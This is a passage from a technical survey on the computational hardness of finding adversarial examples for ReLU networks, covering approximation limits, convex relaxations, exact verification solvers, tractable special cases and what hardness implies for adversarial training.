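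The 0.878 ratio gives an approximation ratio for the minimum distortion, but not for the margin, since it applies to the output before the threshold is subtracted. Within radius $\varepsilon$ of an input where all the terms $|x_i - x_j|$ are zero, the maximum output is $2\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$, so with threshold $\tau$ the minimum distortion is $\tau / (2\,\mathrm{MaxCut}(G))$. An attacker who knows a cut of 0.878 times the maximum size can cross the threshold within $1/0.878 \approx 1.14$ times this distance.

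These guarantees apply only to networks with one hidden layer, non-negative output weights, and ReLUs in pairs that each compute $|x_i - x_j|$, and only for an $\ell_\infty$ threat set centred as above.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an algorithm for classifiers whose margin is a polynomial of degree 2 in the input. A network with one hidden layer computes such a polynomial if its units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the algorithm either shows that the ball contains no adversarial example or finds one within a radius larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. It rounds the solution of a semidefinite program, which can lose a factor of order $\log n$ in the value of a quadratic function. A purely quadratic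 function grows with the square of the perturbation, so enlarging the radius by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ makes up for the loss. The paper also adapts the method to attack ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but the guarantee applies only to the polynomial classifiers.

### No ratio on the margin

For general ReLU networks, Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. One of their constructions starts from a graph whose vertices are each given one of $k$ colours. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a graph contains a clique with one vertex of each colour, meaning $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another.

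The network has one input per colour. Each vertex is assigned a positive integer, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. An input selects a vertex when it equals that vertex's integer. For each colour, three ReLUs per vertex produce a narrow spike of height 1 at that vertex's integer. For each pair of colours, three ReLUs per edge produce a spike of height 1 where the two inputs add up to the sum of the integers at the edge's endpoints. The output is the sum of one term per colour and one per pair of colours, each between 0 and 1.

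With 10 colours, there are $10 + 45 = 55$ terms. If the graph contains the clique, selecting its vertices gives an output of 55. If it doesn't, at least one term is 0 at every input, so the output never exceeds 54. An algorithm with an error of 10% could not distinguish these cases.

Now give the right class a constant score of 54. The largest margin is then 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't. An attack with ratio $\alpha$, however large $\alpha$ is, therefore returns a positive margin exactly when the clique exists.

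Limits such as 16/17 are much harder to prove. They rest on the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which translates a formula into a list of tests, each of which reads only a fixed number of bits of a proposed proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test. If not, no proof passes more than half of them. This turns a difference of one unsatisfied clause into a factor of two. A classifier doesn't need the theorem, because subtracting its threshold is enough to turn a difference of 1 into an infinite ratio.

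Missing a margin of 1 matters even when the scores go up to 55, because the sign of the margin decides whether the attack succeeds. An additive guarantee, though less harsh than a ratio for quantities near zero, doesn't avoid the problem either. If we multiply both scores by a constant $c$, the largest loss is above $c$ when the clique exists and at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, when it doesn't. An attack with an additive error below $c - 0.69$ would therefore find the clique. Since $c$ can be as large as the format of the weights allows, no fixed additive error is achievable for all ReLU networks. Limiting the size of the weights would block this argument, but not the one for the normalized cut network, whose output stays between 0 and 1.

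### No ratio on the distortion

Weng and colleagues proved the first limit on approximating the minimum distortion, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates). They reduced from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest of $d$ given sets that together contain all $n$ elements. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the set with the most uncovered elements, uses at most about $\ln n$ times as many sets as necessary. No polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ unless P = NP, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

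Their network has one input $u_j$ per set, and the clean input is all zeros. With $\delta = 1/d$, it computes for each set

$$t_j = -\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - u_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_j - 1 + \delta),$$

which is positive only if $u_j$ exceeds $1 - 1/d$. For each element, the network takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all elements. (ReLUs can compute this, because $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$.) The output is $-\delta$ at the clean input. It is positive exactly when every element belongs to some set with $u_j > 1 - 1/d$, in other words when the sets with large inputs form a cover. Each of them adds just over $1 - 1/d$ to the $\ell_1$ distance, so the minimum distortion is $1 - 1/d$ times the size of the smallest cover.

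For example, take the elements 1 to 4 and the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. The smallest cover consists of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, so the minimum distortion is $2 \cdot \frac23 = \frac43$. An attack that approximated this distortion would approximate the smallest cover equally well.

Weng and colleagues state the bound with $n$ as the number of neurons, but in their construction $n$ is the number of elements, and computing the maxima and minima takes additional ReLUs. The hard instances still have polynomial size, so the extra ReLUs can reduce the constant in front of the logarithm, but the bound still grows logarithmically.

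The logarithm would leave room for a guarantee of, say, $2 \ln n$. The weighted-graph network of Froese, Grillo and Skutella rules that out too. Recall that $\varphi(x) = \sum w_{ij}|x_i - x_j|$ has integer weights, some of them negative, and that deciding whether any cut has positive total weight is NP-complete. Add one input $z$, choose a large number $R$, and consider the margin

$$m(x, z) = \varphi(x) + \frac{z}{R} - 1,$$

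with the clean input at the origin. If some cut has positive weight, $\varphi$ is at least 1 at the corresponding corner of $[0,1]^n$, and a tiny positive $z$ makes the margin positive. The minimum $\ell_\infty$ distortion is then at most 1. If no cut has positive weight, $\varphi$ is never positive, so $z$ has to exceed $R$, and the minimum distortion is $R$.

An algorithm with a ratio below $R$ could tell these cases apart. Since $R = 10^{100}$ takes only 101 digits to write, the argument rules out every useful ratio. Shrinking the input scale by a factor of $R$ brings both distances into the range of pixel values. The argument also works for the other norms, where the smaller distance is at most $n$ instead of 1. The ratio of 1.14 for cut networks does not contradict this, because it requires non-negative weights.

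### The Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its output can change relative to the change in its input. If the margin function has constant $L$ over the threat set, then

$$\max_{\delta \in S} m(x + \delta) \le m(x) + \varepsilon L,$$

so a good upper bound on $L$ would give certificates. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, show that approximating $L$ is hard too. They reduced from the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. The network has one input per vertex, which labels the vertex with $+1$ or $-1$. One unit per vertex switches on only when that vertex is labelled close to $+1$ and all its neighbours close to $-1$, so the units that are on always form an independent set. Each of them adds 1 to the size of the gradient. The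 Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate: the best possible ratio grows almost in proportion to the number of vertices.

Froese and colleagues show that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any ratio is hard for networks with at least two hidden layers. They take a network for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and pass that output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm with any approximation ratio could tell these cases apart and so solve the original problem.

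Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem under the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH). Weng and colleagues strengthened theirs by showing that, if ETH holds, no algorithm with running time $2^{o(n^c)}$ achieves the logarithmic ratio, for some constant $c > 0$. The refutations of October 2026 showed that ETH is false, and within a month Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. As Szeider points out, every lower bound that assumes ETH now has a false premise.

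OpenAI's algorithm doesn't affect the results that assume only P ≠ NP, such as the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis, which Froese and colleagues restate as NP-hardness. A bound like the one by Weng and colleagues would also follow from a weaker assumption, that 3SAT needs time $2^{n^a}$ for some $a > 0$. The algorithm doesn't contradict this assumption, because its running time, roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ according to Computational Complexity, is larger than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for large $n$.

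### Convex relaxations

A convex relaxation approaches the maximum from above. Suppose the argument $z$ of an unstable ReLU ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The standard linear relaxation replaces the equation $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with the inequalities

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU on this interval. Maximizing the margin under such inequalities is a linear program, and its value is an upper bound on the true maximum.

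The bound can be loose. For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the relaxation allows $y = 1/2$ at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0. In the cut network, the two ReLUs of an edge can therefore contribute a total of 1 even when the edge's coordinates are equal. The upper bound is the number of edges, which is 3 for the triangle, so the linear program cannot certify the classifier with threshold 2.5, although the semidefinite program can.

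On cut networks the bound is too high by a factor of at most 2, since every graph has a cut with half its edges. With negative weights there is no such limit. Consider

$$\varphi(a, b, c) = |a - b| - |a - c| - |b - c|$$

on the box $[0,1]^3$. By the triangle inequality it is never positive, so its maximum is 0. But at $a = b = c = 1/2$ the relaxation allows $|a - b|$ to count as 1 and the other two terms as 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. A classifier with margin $\varphi - 1/2$ is robust over the whole box, and this relaxation cannot prove it.

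A tighter relaxation can help on particular networks, as the semidefinite program does for the triangle, but no polynomial-time relaxation has a bounded ratio on every network unless P = NP. An upper bound within a factor $\alpha$ of a non-negative maximum is zero exactly when the maximum is zero, so computing it would settle whether the maximum is zero, the same NP-hard question that an attack with that ratio would settle.

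In practice the gaps are finite but substantial. Weng and colleagues bounded each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which is looser than the triangle but needs no linear program. On small networks, their method certified distances between a half and a third of the exact minimum distortion that Reluplex found, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. It also handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* solved the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, to test whether such shortcuts cause the looseness. This did not significantly narrow the gap between certificates and attacks.

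### How much accuracy training needs

Adversarial training could work with much less than an exact attack. Write $J(\theta)$ for the true objective and $A(\theta)$ for the average loss under the attack, and suppose that the attack misses at most $\eta$ on average at any weights. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize $A$ and let $\theta^*$ minimize $J$. Then

$$J(\hat\theta) \;\le\; A(\hat\theta) + \eta \;\le\; A(\theta^*) + \eta \;\le\; J(\theta^*) + \eta.$$

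The last step holds because an attack never finds a loss above the maximum. So if the outer minimization succeeds, training with the imperfect attack gives a worst-case loss at most $\eta$ above the optimum. By the same argument, if the attack always found a loss within a factor $\alpha$ of the maximum, the worst-case loss after training would be within a factor $\alpha$ of the optimum.

A guarantee on distance would also be useful. Suppose an attack with radius $1.14\varepsilon$ always found a loss at least as high as the maximum within radius $\varepsilon$. A loss below 0.69 under this attack would then certify robustness at radius $\varepsilon$, but the model would have to be trained to withstand perturbations 14% larger than necessary.

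Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack offers any of these guarantees on all ReLU networks. Training only needs the guarantee to hold on average over the data and for the weights that training passes through. However, no known theorem establishes even this weaker guarantee for a class of ReLU networks broad enough to include practical image classifiers. The hardness proofs don't rule out such a theorem, because they use specially constructed networks rather than trained ones.

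## Which networks and threat sets make the exact problem easy?

The hardness proofs need networks with many ReLUs that switch on and off within the threat set, and with enough inputs or layers to encode a graph or a formula. Without these, an exact attack can be fast. The simplest case is a network with no ReLUs.

### Affine networks

Without ReLUs, a network computes an affine map however many layers it has. Each margin then has the form $m(x + \delta) = m(x) + w \cdot \delta$ for some weight vector $w$. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball every coordinate can move independently, and $w_i \delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the sign of $w_i$ and size $\varepsilon$. Hence

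$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x+\delta) = m(x) + \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

With two classes, FGSM finds this perturbation in one step. With more than two, the attacker applies the formula to each wrong class in turn. The margin can change a lot even when no coordinate moves far. For an image with 784 pixels, weights of average absolute value 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin rises by $0.1 \cdot 784 \cdot 0.05 \approx 3.9$. The same formula gives the minimum distortion, $-m(x)/\|w\|_1$.

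The problem is just as easy under other norms. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the best perturbation points along $w$ and raises the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In an $\ell_1$ ball, it changes only the coordinate whose weight is largest in magnitude, by the full $\varepsilon$. Wurm notes that the standard verification questions about affine networks are all linear programs, and therefore in P.

The same formula applies to a ReLU network if every ReLU is stable over the threat set, with $w$ equal to the gradient of the margin at $x$. Every ReLU is stable when the radius is small enough, unless the input lies on a boundary where some ReLU switches. In the cut network, the clean input's coordinates are all equal, so it lies on every such boundary and the problem stays hard at every radius.

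### Few unstable ReLUs

A network with $k$ unstable ReLUs has at most $2^k$ on/off patterns to check, and each takes one linear program. The number of programs stays polynomial in the network's size as long as $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that size.

Trained networks have more unstable ReLUs than that, but a solver rarely has to try every pattern. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1. If the ReLU's argument $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ has to satisfy

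$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

The constraints force $y = 0$ when $a = 0$ and $y = z$ when $a = 1$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. The solver first maximizes the margin over this relaxation. If the maximum isn't positive, a single linear program has ruled out all $2^k$ patterns. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and treats each half of the problem the same way.

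Tjeng and colleagues tested this on classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table gives averages per image. An unstable ReLU here means one that the solver could not prove stable, and a dismissed class is one that it proved could never get the top score.

| Training method and architecture | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong classes dismissed (of 9) | Time (s) |
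|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| PGD, same architecture | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Certified bound, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| PGD, two layers of 200 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Semidefinite bound, one layer of 500 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

For the network in the top row, 121 unstable ReLUs allow about $3 \times 10^{36}$ patterns. The solver examined an average of 1.9 nodes of its search tree (median zero), with one linear program per node. Bounding the ReLUs' inputs before the search took almost all of the 3.5 seconds. The same architecture trained with PGD had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long. For that network, the solver left 3% of the images undecided after 20 minutes each.

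The number of unstable ReLUs predicts these times better than the total number of ReLUs, but doesn't determine them. Two of the networks have about 300 unstable ReLUs each, yet the one with 500 ReLUs in total took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The solver could rule out most wrong classes for the larger network but none for the smaller one.

Networks can also be trained for stability. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) started from an adversarially trained MNIST network. With an hour for each image, the exact solver could prove this network robust on only 19% of images. Pushing small weights to zero made the linear programs smaller. With this change alone, the solver proved robustness on 89% of images within two minutes each, and the average time fell from 2,970 seconds to 12.

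They then added a penalty for every ReLU to the training loss,

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are bounds on the ReLU's argument over the threat set. If the bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, $lu$ is positive and the penalty is close to $-1$. For $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ it is close to $+1$. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes the largest and smallest possible values through the network one layer at a time. This overestimates the range, so training penalizes some stable ReLUs but never overlooks an unstable one. The penalty made exact verification another 4 to 13 times faster. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the solver proved robustness on 94% of MNIST images, in half a second on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it managed 46% at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and 20% at $8/255$.

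Stability is harder to keep at larger radii and in larger networks. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained MNIST networks with 1.9 million parameters for radius 0.3. After PGD training, 69% of the ReLUs were stable at radius 0.1, 10% at 0.2 and none at 0.3. Xiao and colleagues' penalty did worse in this comparison, keeping 48%, 4% and none stable. Liu and colleagues used a different penalty, which needs no bounds. A gradient search looks for the perturbation that changes the ReLUs' arguments most, and training makes the arguments at the clean and perturbed inputs more alike. This kept 92%, 69% and 53% of the ReLUs stable at the same three radii.

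At radius 0.2, a current solver then proved robustness on 46% of images, compared with 0.2% for the PGD-trained network, although the two networks were about equally accurate under a PGD attack. At radius 0.3, the solver proved robustness on no images within its two-minute limit. More than half the ReLUs were stable, but in a network of this size the rest still left far too many activation patterns to check.

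### Convex margins and the $\ell_1$ ball

A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, because every point of the polytope is a weighted average of corners and the function's value there is at most the same average of its values at the corners. If the margin is convex and the threat set is a polytope, an exact attack only has to evaluate the network at the corners.

The $\ell_\infty$ ball in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, about $10^{236}$ for 784 pixels. The $\ell_1$ ball has only $2d$, because each corner changes a single coordinate, up or down, by the full amount allowed. For 784 pixels, the attack therefore takes 1,568 evaluations of the network, one per corner.

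The cut network is convex, so this method finds its maximum. Moving one coordinate of the centre by $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ for every edge at the corresponding vertex and nothing for the other edges. The maximum over the $\ell_1$ ball is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the largest number of edges at any vertex, which is easy to count. Maximising the same network over the $\ell_\infty$ ball requires finding the size of the largest cut. For the triangle at $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the maximum is 1 over the $\ell_1$ ball and 2 over the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

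A short calculation shows what happens for other norms. Take a network without biases, $g(\delta) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot \delta)$. A ReLU keeps its argument only if that is positive, so $g(\delta)$ is the largest value of $\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot \delta$ over all subsets $I$ of the ReLUs. Each subset gives a linear function, whose maximum we already know, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g(\delta) = \varepsilon \max_I \Big\| \sum_{i \in I} w_i \Big\|_*,$$

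where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that appeared in the affine case: $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ threat set, $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$, and the largest absolute coordinate for $\ell_1$. To maximize a single coordinate of the sum, we include exactly the vectors that are positive there. To find the subset whose sum has the greatest $\ell_2$ length is NP-hard, and so is the $\ell_1$ version, as Shenmaier proved in work that Froese and colleagues cite. The advantage of the $\ell_1$ ball therefore doesn't extend to the $\ell_2$ ball.

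Convexity is a strong requirement, because in a two-class classifier a margin that is convex for both classes must be affine. A ReLU network's margin is convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, but swapping the right and wrong classes changes the margin's sign, so a margin that is convex for inputs of one class is concave for inputs of the other. Concave margins are easy to attack in any of these norms, because every local maximum is a global one. Negative weights can make the problem hard again. The weighted cut network, whose output weights can be negative, is hard to attack in every norm, including $\ell_1$.

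The range of valid pixel values also affects how hard the problem is. An $\ell_1$ ball of radius $n/2$ around the centre of the box $[0,1]^n$ contains the whole box. If the perturbed image has to stay in the box, the threat set is therefore the box itself, and the attacker again has to find the largest cut.

### Few inputs

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space. When the input has few dimensions, a large number of hyperplanes can't produce every on/off pattern. For example, three ReLUs have eight possible patterns, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

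In general, a new hyperplane splits every region it passes through in two. The earlier hyperplanes divide the new one into pieces, one for each region that it splits, and these pieces are themselves regions in one dimension less. Adding the splits up gives at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions for $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions. For 100 neurons and three inputs this is

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751,$$

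compared with $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ patterns. At a millisecond per linear program, checking every region would take under three minutes.

Froese and colleagues extend the enumeration to deeper networks. For each region, their algorithm stores the inequalities that define it and the affine map that the network computes on it. The inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are affine on that region, so these ReLUs also switch along hyperplanes, and the algorithm cuts the region along them. After the last hidden layer, it solves one linear program per region to find the largest margin inside the threat set. Each hidden layer can multiply the number of regions by about $n^d$, so a network with $\ell$ layers takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 neurons to the example raises the bound to 28 billion regions and the running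 time from three minutes to most of a year.

The method doesn't reduce the search for an image with 784 inputs. With 100 neurons, the sum of binomial coefficients is the full $2^{100}$, because 100 hyperplanes in 784 dimensions can produce every pattern. This is true even if natural images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, since the threat set contains perturbations in all 784 directions. The method does help when the attacker has few degrees of freedom. If the attacker can change only three fixed pixels, the network restricted to those pixels has three inputs, and the count of 166,751 applies.

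An algorithm that avoids the exponent $d$ would ideally run in time $\rho(d) \cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the problem in bits, $\rho$ can be any function, and $c$ doesn't depend on $d$. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. One such problem is deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, which takes time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial.

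Finding a positive margin probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameter is the number of inputs. The network that Froese and colleagues built from a graph with $k$ colours has one input per colour, so the number of inputs equals the size of the clique. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the attack would then give one for finding cliques. That problem is W[1]-hard, so every problem in a large class called W[1] would also have such an algorithm, which few specialists expect to be possible. For $\ell$ layers the attack is W[$\ell-1$]-hard. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems about formulas with more and more alternating levels of "and" and "or", and each extra layer lets the network evaluate one more level.

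The same construction led to a sharper bound. Under the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), finding a clique of size $k$ in a graph with $n$ vertices takes more than $\rho(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps, for any function $\rho$. An attack that ran in $\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps would find cliques faster than this, so Froese and colleagues concluded that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. The refutations of ETH by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 removed the premise of this bound, though they don't by themselves give a faster attack. W[$\ell-1$]-hardness doesn't depend on ETH, but it is only evidence against an exponent that stays fixed as $d$ grows, and it is compatible with a running time such as $N^{\sqrt d}$.

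Having few inputs also helps only if the network is shallow. The proof that one input is enough for NP-hardness encodes a list of choices in the digits of a single number. For example, the attacker enters 274 to choose variables 2, 7 and 4 out of ten. The first layer extracts the leading digit with a staircase function built from ReLUs, the next layer extracts the second digit, and so on. The remaining layers check whether the chosen variables satisfy the formula. With more inputs, the attacker can spread the digits over several numbers and the network can extract them in parallel, so it needs fewer layers.

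### Smooth networks with a penalty on distance

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* changes the attacker's problem instead of restricting the number of pieces. It drops the limit on the size of the perturbation and charges for distance:

$$\phi_\gamma(x) = \max_{\delta}\Big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big].$$

If the loss is smooth in the input, meaning its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, then it curves upwards by at most $\beta$ in any direction. The penalty curves downwards by $\gamma$ in every direction. When $\gamma > \beta$, the whole expression is therefore strongly concave, with a single maximum that gradient ascent approaches at a geometric rate. For $\gamma = 3\beta$, a suitable step size at least halves the distance to the maximum each step, so ten steps reduce it by a factor of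 at least a thousand.

The benefit carries over to training. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent on the penalized objective approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training of a nonconvex model, apart from a fixed error if the inner maximization is inexact. In its experiments, which used 15 gradient steps per attack, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

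The solution $\delta^*$ is also an exact attack in the original sense. Any perturbation no larger than $\delta^*$ pays no more in penalty, so it can't have a higher loss, or it would have been the better solution. Hence $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation within radius $\|\delta^*\|_2$. The attacker chooses $\gamma$, however, and the radius follows from it and differs from one input to the next. For a radius $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance, the method only gives the upper bound

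$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \le \phi_\gamma(x) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\varepsilon^2,$$

which is exact when $\varepsilon$ happens to equal $\|\delta^*\|_2$.

The guarantee also covers only small perturbations. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $\gamma\delta^*$, so $\|\delta^*\|_2$ is the norm of that gradient divided by $\gamma$. Allowing larger perturbations requires lowering $\gamma$, and once $\gamma$ falls below $\beta$, concavity is no longer guaranteed. In the paper's main MNIST experiment, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When the penalty was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them.

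ReLU networks are excluded altogether, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero and no finite $\beta$ exists. Even for the one-dimensional function $|\delta| = \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta)$, the penalized problem has two separate maxima, at $\pm 1/\gamma$, however large $\gamma$ is. The bias-free network $g$ shows that this is more than a technicality. If $M$ is its maximum over the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1, then scaling $\delta$ gives

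$$\max_\delta \Big[g(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big] = \max_{r \ge 0}\Big[rM - \frac{\gamma}{2}r^2\Big] = \frac{M^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Solving the penalized problem for any $\gamma$ would give $M$, which is NP-hard to compute. The paper therefore replaces ReLUs with exponential linear units, which have no kink at zero because they return $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ otherwise.

The guarantee also does not extend to the $\ell_\infty$ threat sets common in adversarial training. The squared $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the coordinate that moves furthest, so the penalty adds no downward curvature along the others. The paper offers only a heuristic for this case. Its networks trained with the $\ell_2$ penalty matched or outperformed PGD-trained ones against imperceptible perturbations, but did worse against large ones, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

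## What does hardness rule out for training attacks and for real attackers?

Adversarial training uses the loss that its attack finds as a stand-in for the true maximum. Calling the attack "effectively optimal" would justify this, but the phrase can mean at least four things:

- Exact: the attack finds the worst perturbation on every ReLU network and every input.
- Within a fixed ratio: on every network and input, the attack comes within some fixed factor of the worst perturbation.
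- Typically near-exact: on the networks that training produces, the attack comes close to the maximum for almost all inputs.
- Unbeatable: no attacker with polynomial time does better.

Under standard assumptions, hardness rules out an efficient attack that always finds the worst-case perturbation, or that always comes within a fixed ratio of the optimum. It doesn't determine whether an attack usually comes close to the optimum, and it doesn't prevent a stronger attack from beating an existing one.

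### From hardness to each claim

PGD isn't an exact attack. In the cut network for the square, for example, the corner $(1,1,0,0)$ gives an output of 2, while the maximum is 4. At that corner the gradient pushes every coordinate against the side of the box that it already touches, so PGD stays there. Because finding the worst-case perturbation is NP-hard, no other polynomial-time attack can be exact on all ReLU networks either, unless P = NP.

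PGD with a fixed number of steps runs in polynomial time, but it usually starts from a random point, and P ≠ NP rules out only algorithms without randomness. If a fast randomized attack found an adversarial example at least half the time whenever one existed, every NP problem would have a fast randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers yes, because running the network confirms each success. Most complexity theorists doubt that randomness helps this much, so ruling out such an attack requires an assumption only slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

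P ≠ NP is unproven. If P = NP, an exact polynomial-time attack would exist in principle for inputs of fixed precision.

The same premises rule out a fixed approximation ratio for either the margin or the distortion. The premise most open to question is that the claim must cover all ReLU networks. On cut networks alone, an attack can always cross the threshold within 1.14 times the minimum distance.

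An attack's typical accuracy is its accuracy on the networks that training produces. Worst-case hardness is compatible with a fast attack that always succeeds on these networks and with one that fails on half of them, so only measurements or a theorem about trained networks could establish typical accuracy.

The hardness of exact maximization doesn't rule out fast attacks that do much better than PGD. The square is again an example, since PGD can get stuck at 2 while a polynomial-time attack using the semidefinite program of Goemans and Williamson reaches 4. The square has a cut that contains all four edges, so the best vectors in the semidefinite program alternate between $v$ and $-v$, and a random hyperplane separates them into exactly this cut.

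If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time attack can be beaten by another. The first attack fails on some instance, and the second could store the answer to that instance and otherwise copy the first. A sensible definition of an unbeatable attack therefore has to use probabilities, requiring that no other polynomial-time attack succeed noticeably more often on networks and inputs drawn from some distribution. To prove that an attack meets this definition even though it misses many adversarial examples, one would have to show something NP-hardness doesn't, which is that the missed examples are hard to find on average, not just in the worst case, and for every fast algorithm, including those nobody has tried.

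Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, showed that average-case hardness is unavoidable here. Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 50% of test inputs, but that fast attackers find them for only 30%. Draw training data, train the classifier, draw a test input, and write the question "is there a misclassified input within the allowed distance?" as a Boolean formula. Half of these formulas are satisfiable, but no fast algorithm can satisfy more than 30% of them. (The formula spells out the classifier, so the attackers in this argument have to be able to see it.)

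Now bundle many such formulas together and ask for solutions to 40% of them. Almost every bundle has a solution, and by combining bundles Garg and colleagues push the success rate of any fast algorithm to nearly zero. The result is an efficient source of formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve more than a negligible fraction of the time. P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that such a source exists. Someone who admits that PGD misses a noticeable share of adversarial examples, and still calls it unbeatable, is therefore making a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. (If PGD misses almost nothing, it is nearly unbeatable without any assumption about hardness.)

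Garg and colleagues define robustness against computationally bounded attackers as a game in which a challenger trains a classifier and sends the attacker a fresh test input. An attacker can refute a claim of robustness by winning more often than the claimed rate, but no number of failed attacks proves the claim.

### Finding robust weights

An attacker looks for one perturbation that works. A trainer looks for weights against which no perturbation works. For a single input $x$, the two questions are

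$$\text{attack:}\quad \exists\, \delta \in S:\; f_\theta(x+\delta) \ne f_\theta(x), \qquad\quad \text{training:}\quad \exists\, \theta\;\, \forall\, \delta \in S:\; f_\theta(x+\delta) = f_\theta(x),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the class that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns to $x$. Questions of the form "does something exist such that for all…", with a condition that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. This is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NP, and each further level adds one more switch between "exists" and "for all". Marro and Lombardi prove that the training question is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

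Most complexity theorists expect each level of the polynomial hierarchy to be strictly larger than the one below. If so, finding robust weights stays hard even for an algorithm that can solve any NP problem in a single step. The outer minimization would therefore still be hard in the worst case even if exact attacks could be computed instantly.

The reduction starts from a formula whose variables fall into two groups. The trainer sets one group through the weights, which have to be 0 or 1, and the attacker sets the other group through the input. As in their proof for attacks, the network answers 1 wherever the formula is true, except at the clean input, where it always answers 0. It is robust exactly when the trainer's choice leaves the attacker no way to make the formula true. With one weight $w$ and one input variable $b$, consider

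$$(w \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (w \text{ or not } b).$$

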